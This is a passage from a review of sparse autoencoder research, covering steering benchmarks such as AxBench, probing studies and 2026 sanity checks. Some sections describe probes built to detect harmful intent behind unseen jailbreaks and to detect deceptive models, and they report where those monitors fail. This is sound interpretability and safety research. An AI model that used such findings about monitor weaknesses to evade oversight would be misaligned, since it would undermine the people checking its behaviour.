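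This takes about six seconds per latent and needs no labelled data. Among thousands of randomly chosen latents, those in early layers were mostly tied to the input, and high output scores appeared in later layers. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents that scored above 0.9, the promoted tokens appeared about twice as often in steered text. That result is partly circular, because the score already measures whether those tokens become more likely. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks the steered text for the concept given in the latent's description.

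Here are their results on Gemma-2-9B beside those from AxBench:

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | AxBench | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
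| Difference-in-means | AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered latents with AxBench's published SAE scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Their unfiltered latents already scored higher than AxBench's, and they suggest this may be because they drew different instructions or because the judge was unstable. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini.

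Their appendix points to another likely cause. They average each rating over the five test answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first. Suppose one fluent answer fully expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept. AxBench would score both answers 0. Their method would first average the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency to 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2. Their order of calculation can never give a lower score and often gives a higher one, so their numbers aren't really comparable with the others in the table.

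AxBench links each concept to one latent. If that latent has a low output score, the filter drops the concept rather than finding a better latent for it. The other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts. A user who wants to steer towards a dropped concept learns only that its latent probably won't work.

Later tests of the idea gave conflicting results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, ran the official AxBench code on Gemma-2-2B and saw no benefit from the output score. To account for dropped concepts, they plotted steering score against the share of concepts kept and compared filters by the area under the curve. Their own filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of what activates a latent and what it promotes, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. These figures imply that the output score did about 6% worse than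 no filter. They note that they used a smaller model and a different judge, and they don't regard their result as disproving the original.

However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that a related measure, the change in the model's confidence in its tokens, raised average steering scores on three models. The relative gain was largest on Gemma-2-2B, where the output score had failed. So selecting latents by their effects can help, but researchers haven't settled on a reliable measure.

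Later work has supported the underlying diagnosis more than the filter. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both the text that activates them and the text they promote. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents. One latent activates on text about tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. Another activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A description based only on activating text, like those from which AxBench took its concepts, will often be a poor guide to steering.

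### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, proposed replacing the descriptions with human labels as names for latents. The labels were the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, put on their posts. Jørgensen and Hansen used 11 of its forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

For each post, they recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active. They measured how well that share predicted each tag, using a version of the F1 score. F1 is high only if the latent is active on most posts with the tag and on few without it, and their version corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped tags with too few posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. These included latents for China, dinosaurs and Formula 1.

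They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and tuned the strength separately for each latent, on 20 instructions rather than AxBench's ten. To guard against overfitting, they developed the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums and kept layer 17 for testing.

With tags from several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model. Jørgensen and Hansen plot the SAEs' scores without listing them. The SAEs were rated nearly as high as prompting for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap with prompting in the overall score must come from fluency and following instructions. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

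They also identified which changes mattered. Removing the output score made only a modest difference. So did switching between SAEs with few and many active latents, although they had suspected that AxBench's SAEs weren't sparse enough. Their selected latents steered better than random ones even with the old descriptions, so better selection helped even without better labels.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench, where it was tested on AxBench's own concepts, instead of training it on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher with them, so LoRA might well have scored higher too. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs from a different suite, so their result may depend on Gemma Scope.

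Jørgensen and Hansen had a fair complaint that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could miss signs of a concept in an answer. It gave 0 for the concept when the model, steered towards "cavalry" and asked for a clearer version of "The chicken is ready to eat", began to discuss a horse. It also gave 0 when the model, steered towards "spain", wrote a comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some answers more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

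### What supervision gives up

Supervised selection gives up some of the SAE's main advantage, its ability to find concepts nobody thought to look for. The SAE still trains without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen's method can only find latents for tags users have already invented. Anyone with tagged posts could also compute a difference-in-means direction from them in one step. The paper doesn't compare the two methods, which would show whether the SAE adds anything once the labels exist.

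Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, made a similar comparison on other tasks. They gave SAE methods and plain steering vectors the same pairs of wanted and unwanted outputs, and let the SAE methods combine many latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the best SAE method produced the wanted sentiment 50.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a difference-in-means vector. On making text less toxic, the scores were 75.5% for the SAE method and 70.8% for the vector. On a third task, where a prompt contradicts what the model has learned, the vector was slightly ahead, at 60.3% to 60.1%. On Llama-2-7B, the SAE methods did better on all three tasks. So an SAE can improve on a plain steering vector even when labels are available, though this study didn't test prompting.

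Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that defenders of SAEs should instead emphasize their use in discovering unknown concepts. In AxBench, the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it. Many methods can do that, and prompting is especially good at it because developers train chat models to follow instructions. SAEs have the advantage when the researcher is looking for concepts they can't name in advance, such as the features of a headline that make people click on it. On this view, AxBench's conclusions about steering are correct but provide little evidence about how useful SAEs are for discovery.

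That seems the better defence, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal. Steering had been the showpiece for SAEs, and researchers who promoted it could reasonably expect someone to compare it with prompting. Prompting still did better than SAE steering with each of the selection methods. Arad and colleagues' best score is about half of prompting's, even with the more lenient calculation, and Jørgensen and Hansen say that their SAEs are "still not fully competitive with prompting".

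### A song in reply

Arora and Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, answered the Danish rebuttal with a joke. Arora asked people on X whether anyone had ever written a "diss track" of their paper. Potts, his adviser, then wrote a rap attacking SAEs, added a second verse attacking causal methods such as DAS for balance, and had an AI music generator perform it. He posted it on 9 June 2026 and later explained the lyrics line by line on a Stanford web page.

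The notes are partly about how the field treated its critics. They don't discuss the rebuttal's experiments, but some of them bear on its argument. Potts says that supervision tends to creep into SAE research, because researchers adjust the setup until they see what they expected or choose training data to suit the task. He also doubts that SAEs offer open-ended discovery, because an SAE has a fixed number of latents, and if a concept is missing, nobody can tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it.

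Potts's argument about cost is less convincing. He estimates that the computing power to train Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and says that thousands or even millions of small supervised models can be cheaper than one large SAE. But his estimate covers the whole suite of more than 2,000 SAEs, an average of $100 to $175 each. Generating data for 16,000 concepts would cost up to $160 at AxBench's maximum of a cent per concept, before any training.

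Potts also repeats AxBench's conclusion that no method working inside the model beats prompting at basic steering. But by April 2026, his own group's leaderboard showed HyperSteer narrowly ahead of prompting, with an average of 0.917 against 0.903 in the two settings where HyperSteer was tested. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce steering vectors and doesn't use an SAE.

### Publication and use

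Wu and colleagues published AxBench at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and Arad and colleagues published their reply the same year at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference. Anyone can submit results to the AxBench leaderboard, which includes entries from critics of the original finding. Arad and colleagues' filtered SAEs rank fifth for steering, with a score of 0.508. The page lists 500 concepts for the evaluation, without a note that their filter removes some of them.

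Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, also hosts Gemma-2-9B directions from ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' rival method. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) borrows only AxBench's scoring. It uses the scoring to judge whether a model can answer at a chosen level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to rank tasks from remembering to creating. The paper's method, which optimises sparse features, scored 0.950 at "understand", against 0.752 for a difference-in-means vector. Every method scored below 0.51 at "remember", because the models kept elaborating when they should only have recalled a fact.

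## February and March 2025: weak probing results and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

AxBench had tested whether SAEs could detect a concept, but its task was so easy that counting words did nearly as well as the best methods. Two groups soon tried harder tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on SAE latents across 113 datasets, and a Google DeepMind team made a similar comparison on one safety task. Ordinary probes did better in both comparisons, and in March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it would do less basic research on SAEs.

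Unlike the AxBench team, these critics had helped to build sparse autoencoders. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and had co-written Gemma Scope. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, of MIT, did their research in Nanda's group at MATS.

### Why latents might make better probes

A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B learns a weight for each of about 3,500 activation values. If there are only a few dozen training examples, or some are mislabeled, a probe with that many weights can fit the data using chance patterns. A probe that uses only 16 latents is much less able to do this, and it has little to learn if one of those latents already represents something close to the target concept.

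However, an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and an imperfect SAE loses some. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected ordinary probes to perform better when data was plentiful and clean. They hoped that in harder conditions the protection against overfitting would outweigh the lost information.

### An earlier warning from GPT-2

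When Kantamneni and colleagues began, there was little evidence on whether SAEs helped with practical tasks. They knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help. In one, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons, and found that intervening on SAE latents worked less well than other methods. The other was Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024).

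Chaudhary and Geiger asked whether one set of SAE latents holds a city's country and another its continent. If so, patching the country latents from Tokyo into a prompt about Toronto should make GPT-2 place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They used 40 cities that GPT-2 Small could place correctly when given five examples. For each of four public SAEs, they trained a mask to select which latents to patch. They did the same with ordinary neurons as a baseline, and used directions learned by DAS, Geiger's own method, as an upper benchmark.

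The score is the average of two percentages, one for how often the country changed as intended and one for how often the continent stayed the same:

| What they patched | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with an extra loss | 59 | 44 |

Only OpenAI's SAE, a TopK model, performed about as well as the neurons, which were probably a weak baseline. At layer 1, the mask selected 89% of the neurons. The country then changed as intended 96% of the time, but the continent stayed correct only 46% of the time. Copying the whole activation would give a similar pattern, because the continent would stay correct only when both cities were on the same continent.

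Some of the damage came from replacing the activation with its SAE reconstruction, before any patching. This reduced the model's accuracy on these facts to 56% with Bloom's SAE at layer 1, and to 1% with one of Apollo's SAEs. But at layer 5 both Apollo SAEs preserved more than 80% and still scored 44, so poor reconstruction can't fully explain the low scores. The high DAS score shows that the activations contain separate directions for country and continent, although DAS had the advantage of training on the task. The study tested only one pair of facts in one small model, so it was little more than a warning.

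### 113 datasets and a "quiver of arrows"

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a broader test. Their 113 datasets each ask a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether ChatGPT wrote a passage. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the team repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each SAE probe as follows:

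1. Run the model on each text and save the layer 20 activation at the last token.
2. Pass the activation through the SAE to get the latents.
3. For each latent, find the average activation on the "yes" texts and on the "no" texts. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression on those latents, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (a decision-tree method), and a small neural network. The team measured every probe by AUC, the ranking score AxBench used for detection, where guessing gives 0.5.

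The team imitated a practitioner who has to pick a method before seeing the test data. They chose the best of the five baselines on validation data and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the pool, chose again the same way, and compared the two results. They called this the "quiver of arrows" because it measures how much a new arrow (the SAE probes) helps an archer who already has several (the baselines). Simply counting wins would have been misleading, because with many SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test sets by luck.

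That procedure works only when the validation data resembles the test data, so when the labels were corrupted or the test texts came from a different source, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | How they created it | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
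| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Translated or otherwise altered test texts, 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes sometimes scored best on the validation data. The procedure picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks in standard conditions and for up to 40 in the harder conditions, but these choices didn't raise the average test score.

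The covariate-shift result has a fairly clear cause in one latent's dependence on language. The latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", gave no indication that it depended on language.

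The team also considered whether the probes had relied on irrelevant latents. On three of the shifted tasks, they used OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the shift had lowered it by much more. So the larger problem seems to be that the relevant latents were too narrow.

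### Gains that disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic a few months earlier, when they posted results on about 60 datasets after a two-week research sprint. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across different amounts of training data, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. The probes did better still when many labels were wrong. The two researchers concluded at the time that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

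In February, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reversed that conclusion in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They said that promising results had repeatedly misled them, then vanished when they looked hard for a better baseline. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". They described three cases.

The first was label noise. SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the team compared the highest test scores of SAE probes and baselines. When the team had to choose between them using validation data, they couldn't reliably tell which would do better, so they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

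The second case, finding faults in datasets, had excited the researchers most. In the dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, yet it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT passages usually ended with a full stop and the human ones more often with a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about style. Nanda then suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large body of unrelated text to see where it was most active, and it was also most active on punctuation.

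Similarly, in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences it fired on were labelled grammatical but plainly weren't. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. But logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences.

The latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA. However, the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the sentences with correct labels. A single latent can't adapt to fit the labels, whether they are right or wrong.

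The third case involved probes that read a whole text instead of only its last token. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took the highest value that each latent, or each number in the raw activation for the baseline, reached anywhere in the text. This is reasonable for latents, which are supposed to mean something individually, but it makes a weak baseline because the individual numbers in an activation usually don't.

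Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. Using the highest value of each latent raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, as long as the baseline saw only the last token. They then built a stronger baseline that learns two vectors, **q** and **v**. For a text with activations **x**₁, **x**₂ and so on, its score is

Σₜ aₜ(**x**ₜ·**v**), where aₜ = exp(**x**ₜ·**q**) / Σₛ exp(**x**ₛ·**q**)

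The vector **q** sets how much attention each token gets, and **v** measures the concept at that token. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of the gain had come from using more tokens, which doesn't require an SAE.

Kantamneni and Engels also checked whether newer SAEs made better probes. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, they found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. The field had spent those months improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and Kantamneni and Engels took the result as a sign that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness.

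They still thought SAEs were more practical for inspecting data. Neuronpedia already lists what each latent responds to, so the punctuation problem was much easier to find with an SAE. They also doubted that their baseline would catch a false cue if it were only the second or third most important thing in a dataset. An SAE probe gives a list of latents that a person can check one by one, rather than the single direction a linear probe gives.

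### Would a perfect autoencoder have won?

A commenter under the follow-up post asked readers to imagine an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent. It would be very valuable for working out how a model computes things, but it might still do worse than an ordinary probe at detecting some concepts. Some may not lie along a direction at layer 20, or at any layer. Others may consist of many small concepts, more than a probe restricted to a few latents can use. An ordinary probe can still work in both cases by combining many weak clues.

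The person replying accepted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features, and that using one layer for every task favours ordinary probes, though probably not by much. But they had hoped SAEs would be useful for more than discovery. If SAEs faithfully capture a model's own concepts and those aren't the concepts people need to detect, SAEs are much less useful in practice.

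Kantamneni and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that even a model's "true" concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their results are therefore good evidence about which probe to use, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs have found what a model represents.

### Detecting harmful intent at DeepMind

The DeepMind team worried instead that it had put a lot of work into SAEs when nobody had a list of a model's true features to compare them with. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, posted by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on 26 March 2025, describes the team's attempt to find something new that SAEs made possible.

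They chose to detect whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. Users disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a useful probe has to recognise harmful intent even when the jailbreak is one it hasn't seen before. The team expected a probe built on a few meaningful latents to do this well, because it would have less opportunity to learn the quirks of particular jailbreaks.

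The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections. It included two jailbreaks that were not in the training set and two new ways of making a prompt innocent, such as asking for the text back in capitals.

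An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the main test. The best single latent was much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse with the unseen jailbreaks, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

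The Google DeepMind team suspected that Gemma Scope was a poor fit for the task because its SAEs had not been trained on real chatbot conversations. They trained the SAEs further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment helps explain the gap. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which uses all the active latents rather than a chosen few. On familiar prompts, its AUC was only 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on the real activation. On unseen jailbreaks, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. Restricting the probe to a few latents can't explain that loss, so the SAE must have dropped or distorted something that helps a probe recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks.

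Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the rest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, particularly as it depends on what the people labelling the data consider harmful. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent misleading cues just as clearly as real ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not steer it towards the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

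SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, a benefit that its scores don't reflect. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for spotting harmful prompts responded to question marks, because every harmful prompt was an instruction and only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the clean-up. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed the problem otherwise, but pointed out that Kantamneni and colleagues had found such problems without SAEs.

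### Why the team changed priorities

In its 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named two main goals: doing more basic science on SAEs and scaling them to larger models. A year later it put the basic science aside, at least for the short term. It planned to study how models change during further training, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

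Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but said it wouldn't have been enough on its own. They gave it weight because it agreed with other work: Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, AxBench on steering and Farrell's team on unlearning. Apollo Research had also just found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The few clear successes seemed niche or contrived to them. In one, SAEs had stopped a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming), a simple concept that an SAE should capture easily.

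The team also listed flaws in the SAEs themselves. Weak activations of a latent often have no clear meaning, and some latents don't activate on clear examples of their supposed concept. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept doesn't activate on particular cases because a more specific latent activates instead. The team doubted that researchers could fix all these flaws, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs.

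The post's conclusions are milder than its title. The researchers wrote that SAEs weren't useless, that other people should keep studying them, and that they might return to SAEs if someone made progress on the main flaws. They saw Matryoshka SAEs, a recent variant, as a promising sign of progress on absorption. They were also unsure what their experiment had tested, since on reflection they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Google extended Gemma Scope to newer models later that year, so it had not abandoned SAE work completely.

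### The argument on X

Several researchers debated the post on X, and Sam Marks of Anthropic copied the exchange into the forum comments. Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, who started the exchange, was confused by the announcement and thought people might disagree about what "fundamental SAE research" meant. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models", because his company cared about the goal rather than a particular design. He was excited by unsupervised learning, which he called the only way to learn something new.

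Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. The first still seemed promising to him, but he thought it was a weaker claim on its own. The DeepMind experiments had tested the other two.

Marks disagreed. He expected that even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into concepts people could understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thought the team had tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. He was grateful for the negative results but thought the team had chosen a task where interpretability was never very likely to help.

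This objection to the sparse probes is sound, and the DeepMind researchers had partly raised it themselves, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the SAE's reconstruction. If the SAE had broken down the activation completely, its reconstruction would have lost nothing, but the probe on it did measurably worse on unseen jailbreaks.

Nanda replied that one task alone had not changed his mind. He also cited repeated failed applications, the flaws in SAEs and the difficulty of finding good uses for them. His team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. He would have been happy if the SAE probe had lost narrowly, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. He agreed that the choice of tasks could have been better and asked for suggestions.

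Marks then argued more broadly that when a simple baseline matches an SAE, the SAE looks less impressive, but interpretability in general also looks less necessary. He gave the example of a game in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning had worked well, so the task needed less insight into the model than he had thought. He also argued that a linear probe isn't really an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. On that view, DeepMind's result counts against interpretability as a whole rather than against SAEs in particular.

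Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind authors, largely agreed. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and now did little mechanistic work, but he still thought SAEs in particular had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

Marks did describe a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had trained a classifier to guess people's occupations from short biographies in which occupation and gender were correlated, then removed the latents that seemed to be about gender. This method requires no examples that break the correlation. He noted that someone had since found that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to his test, using o1 to discard irrelevant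 latents, but it had helped only a little.

### What each side conceded

In the forum discussion, a commenter who seems to have been on the DeepMind team described SAEs as one more unsupervised technique, like clustering. The commenter said such techniques are good for a first look at a model or dataset but can divide the data in odd ways, and that once a researcher has a hypothesis, supervised methods will probably be better for testing it. The commenter thought SAEs could still be useful for generating hypotheses.

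Marks agreed with most of this. He conceded that SAEs had fallen short for the many people who had seen them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He had never relied on that plan himself, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

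By this point they differed mainly over what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He saw more value in using it where the available data can't separate good behaviour from bad. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes may give identical answers on every example researchers have, so a probe trained on those examples can't distinguish them. Another participant doubted that this would happen often, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data, but nobody in the thread had evidence to settle the question.

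One reader thought the DeepMind test was unfair in a more basic way, because it looked for a human concept inside the model, whereas SAEs are meant to find the model's own concepts. The model might have a concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical to it, and an SAE that found that concept would be working as intended. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. This would better test whether latents describe the model, though the DeepMind team could fairly answer that companies need to detect harmful intent.

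Responses on the forum were mostly friendly. A LessWrong moderator chose the post for the site's curated list and praised its authors for publishing negative results and for not overstating how far they had changed their minds.

### A task on which latents won

Goodfire kept using SAEs and later in 2025 reported a case in which SAE-based probes beat other probes. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes work for a Japanese technology company that wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team could train only on artificial messages, but the filter had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

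They ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label every token. All the methods did worse on real messages than on artificial ones, but performance dropped considerably less for the SAE probes than for probes on raw activations. The SAE probes also beat attention-based probes, the kind of baseline that had removed most of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

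Goodfire's researchers were surprised by this and offered several explanations. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Their SAE had only 8 latents per activation dimension, while others had mostly used 32, and a smaller set may divide concepts less finely. They were also labelling individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Language probably mattered too, because on artificial data the SAE probes did better in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone. The team had included Japanese text in the SAE's training, which may have prevented the problem that Kantamneni and colleagues found with "living room" in French.

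Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, also tested DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it had trained directly for the task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of a name or address and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire's case for SAE probes is therefore partly about convenience, because once an SAE and the model it analyses are running, a customer can add another probe at almost no cost, while a specialised model needs more training for each new kind of information.

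## 2026: partly random autoencoders, audited benchmarks and current use in laboratories

Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and trained SAEs on it in the usual way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and four colleagues instead kept the trained language model and held part of each SAE at or near random values. If an SAE scores almost as well when half of it can't learn, the scores are poor evidence that it has found the model's own concepts. They also trained SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the correct answer.

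### Artificial data with known features

Each artificial activation has 100 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions **f**ᵢ of length 1 to serve as the true features, and built each activation as

**x** = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢ**f**ᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are present at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so their capacity matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

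They tried two popular designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.

| Frequency of the features | SAE | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | Both designs | 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| Some far more common than others | BatchTopK | 71% | 297 (9%) |
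| Some far more common than others | JumpReLU | 71% | 225 (7%) |

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, many different sets of 20 can be combined to approximate any given activation, so an SAE can reconstruct activations without finding the features. The loss is low whenever a few latents give a close reconstruction, whichever directions they use.

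Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are correlated and their synthetic ones aren't, but argue that SAEs that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to do better in a realistic one. However, the setting is harder than it looks because the features' directions overlap. If an encoder measures how far an activation points along each true direction, a feature that is present contributes about 1 to its own measurement. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so the 20 features that are present add noise of about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, to every measurement. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then measure above 1 by chance. In the team's experiments on a real model, SAEs typically had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, for which the same calculation gives noise of only 0.26.

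A later version of the paper, however, added two more designs, and one of them, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, which shows that the task isn't impossible. The other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. TopK also did best on a more realistic artificial dataset with correlated features, where the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 to 0.83, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

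Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artifact of the simple setting, because partly random TopK SAEs still compete with fully trained ones on a real model. But that comparison uses the standard metrics, which, according to their main argument, can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. The comparison therefore can't show that TopK fails to find them in a real model.

### Three partly random baselines

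For the second experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the ordinary SAE with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
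- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Everything else was trained as usual on 500 million tokens, so none of these SAEs was wholly untrained. Each took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card.

The team used four measures: explained variance, automated interpretability, probing accuracy with the best one or five latents, and causal editing. The editing test, RAVEL, works like Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment with cities. Its score also averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone.

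In the abstract, they report that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures use the best baseline for each measure. The full results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
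| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
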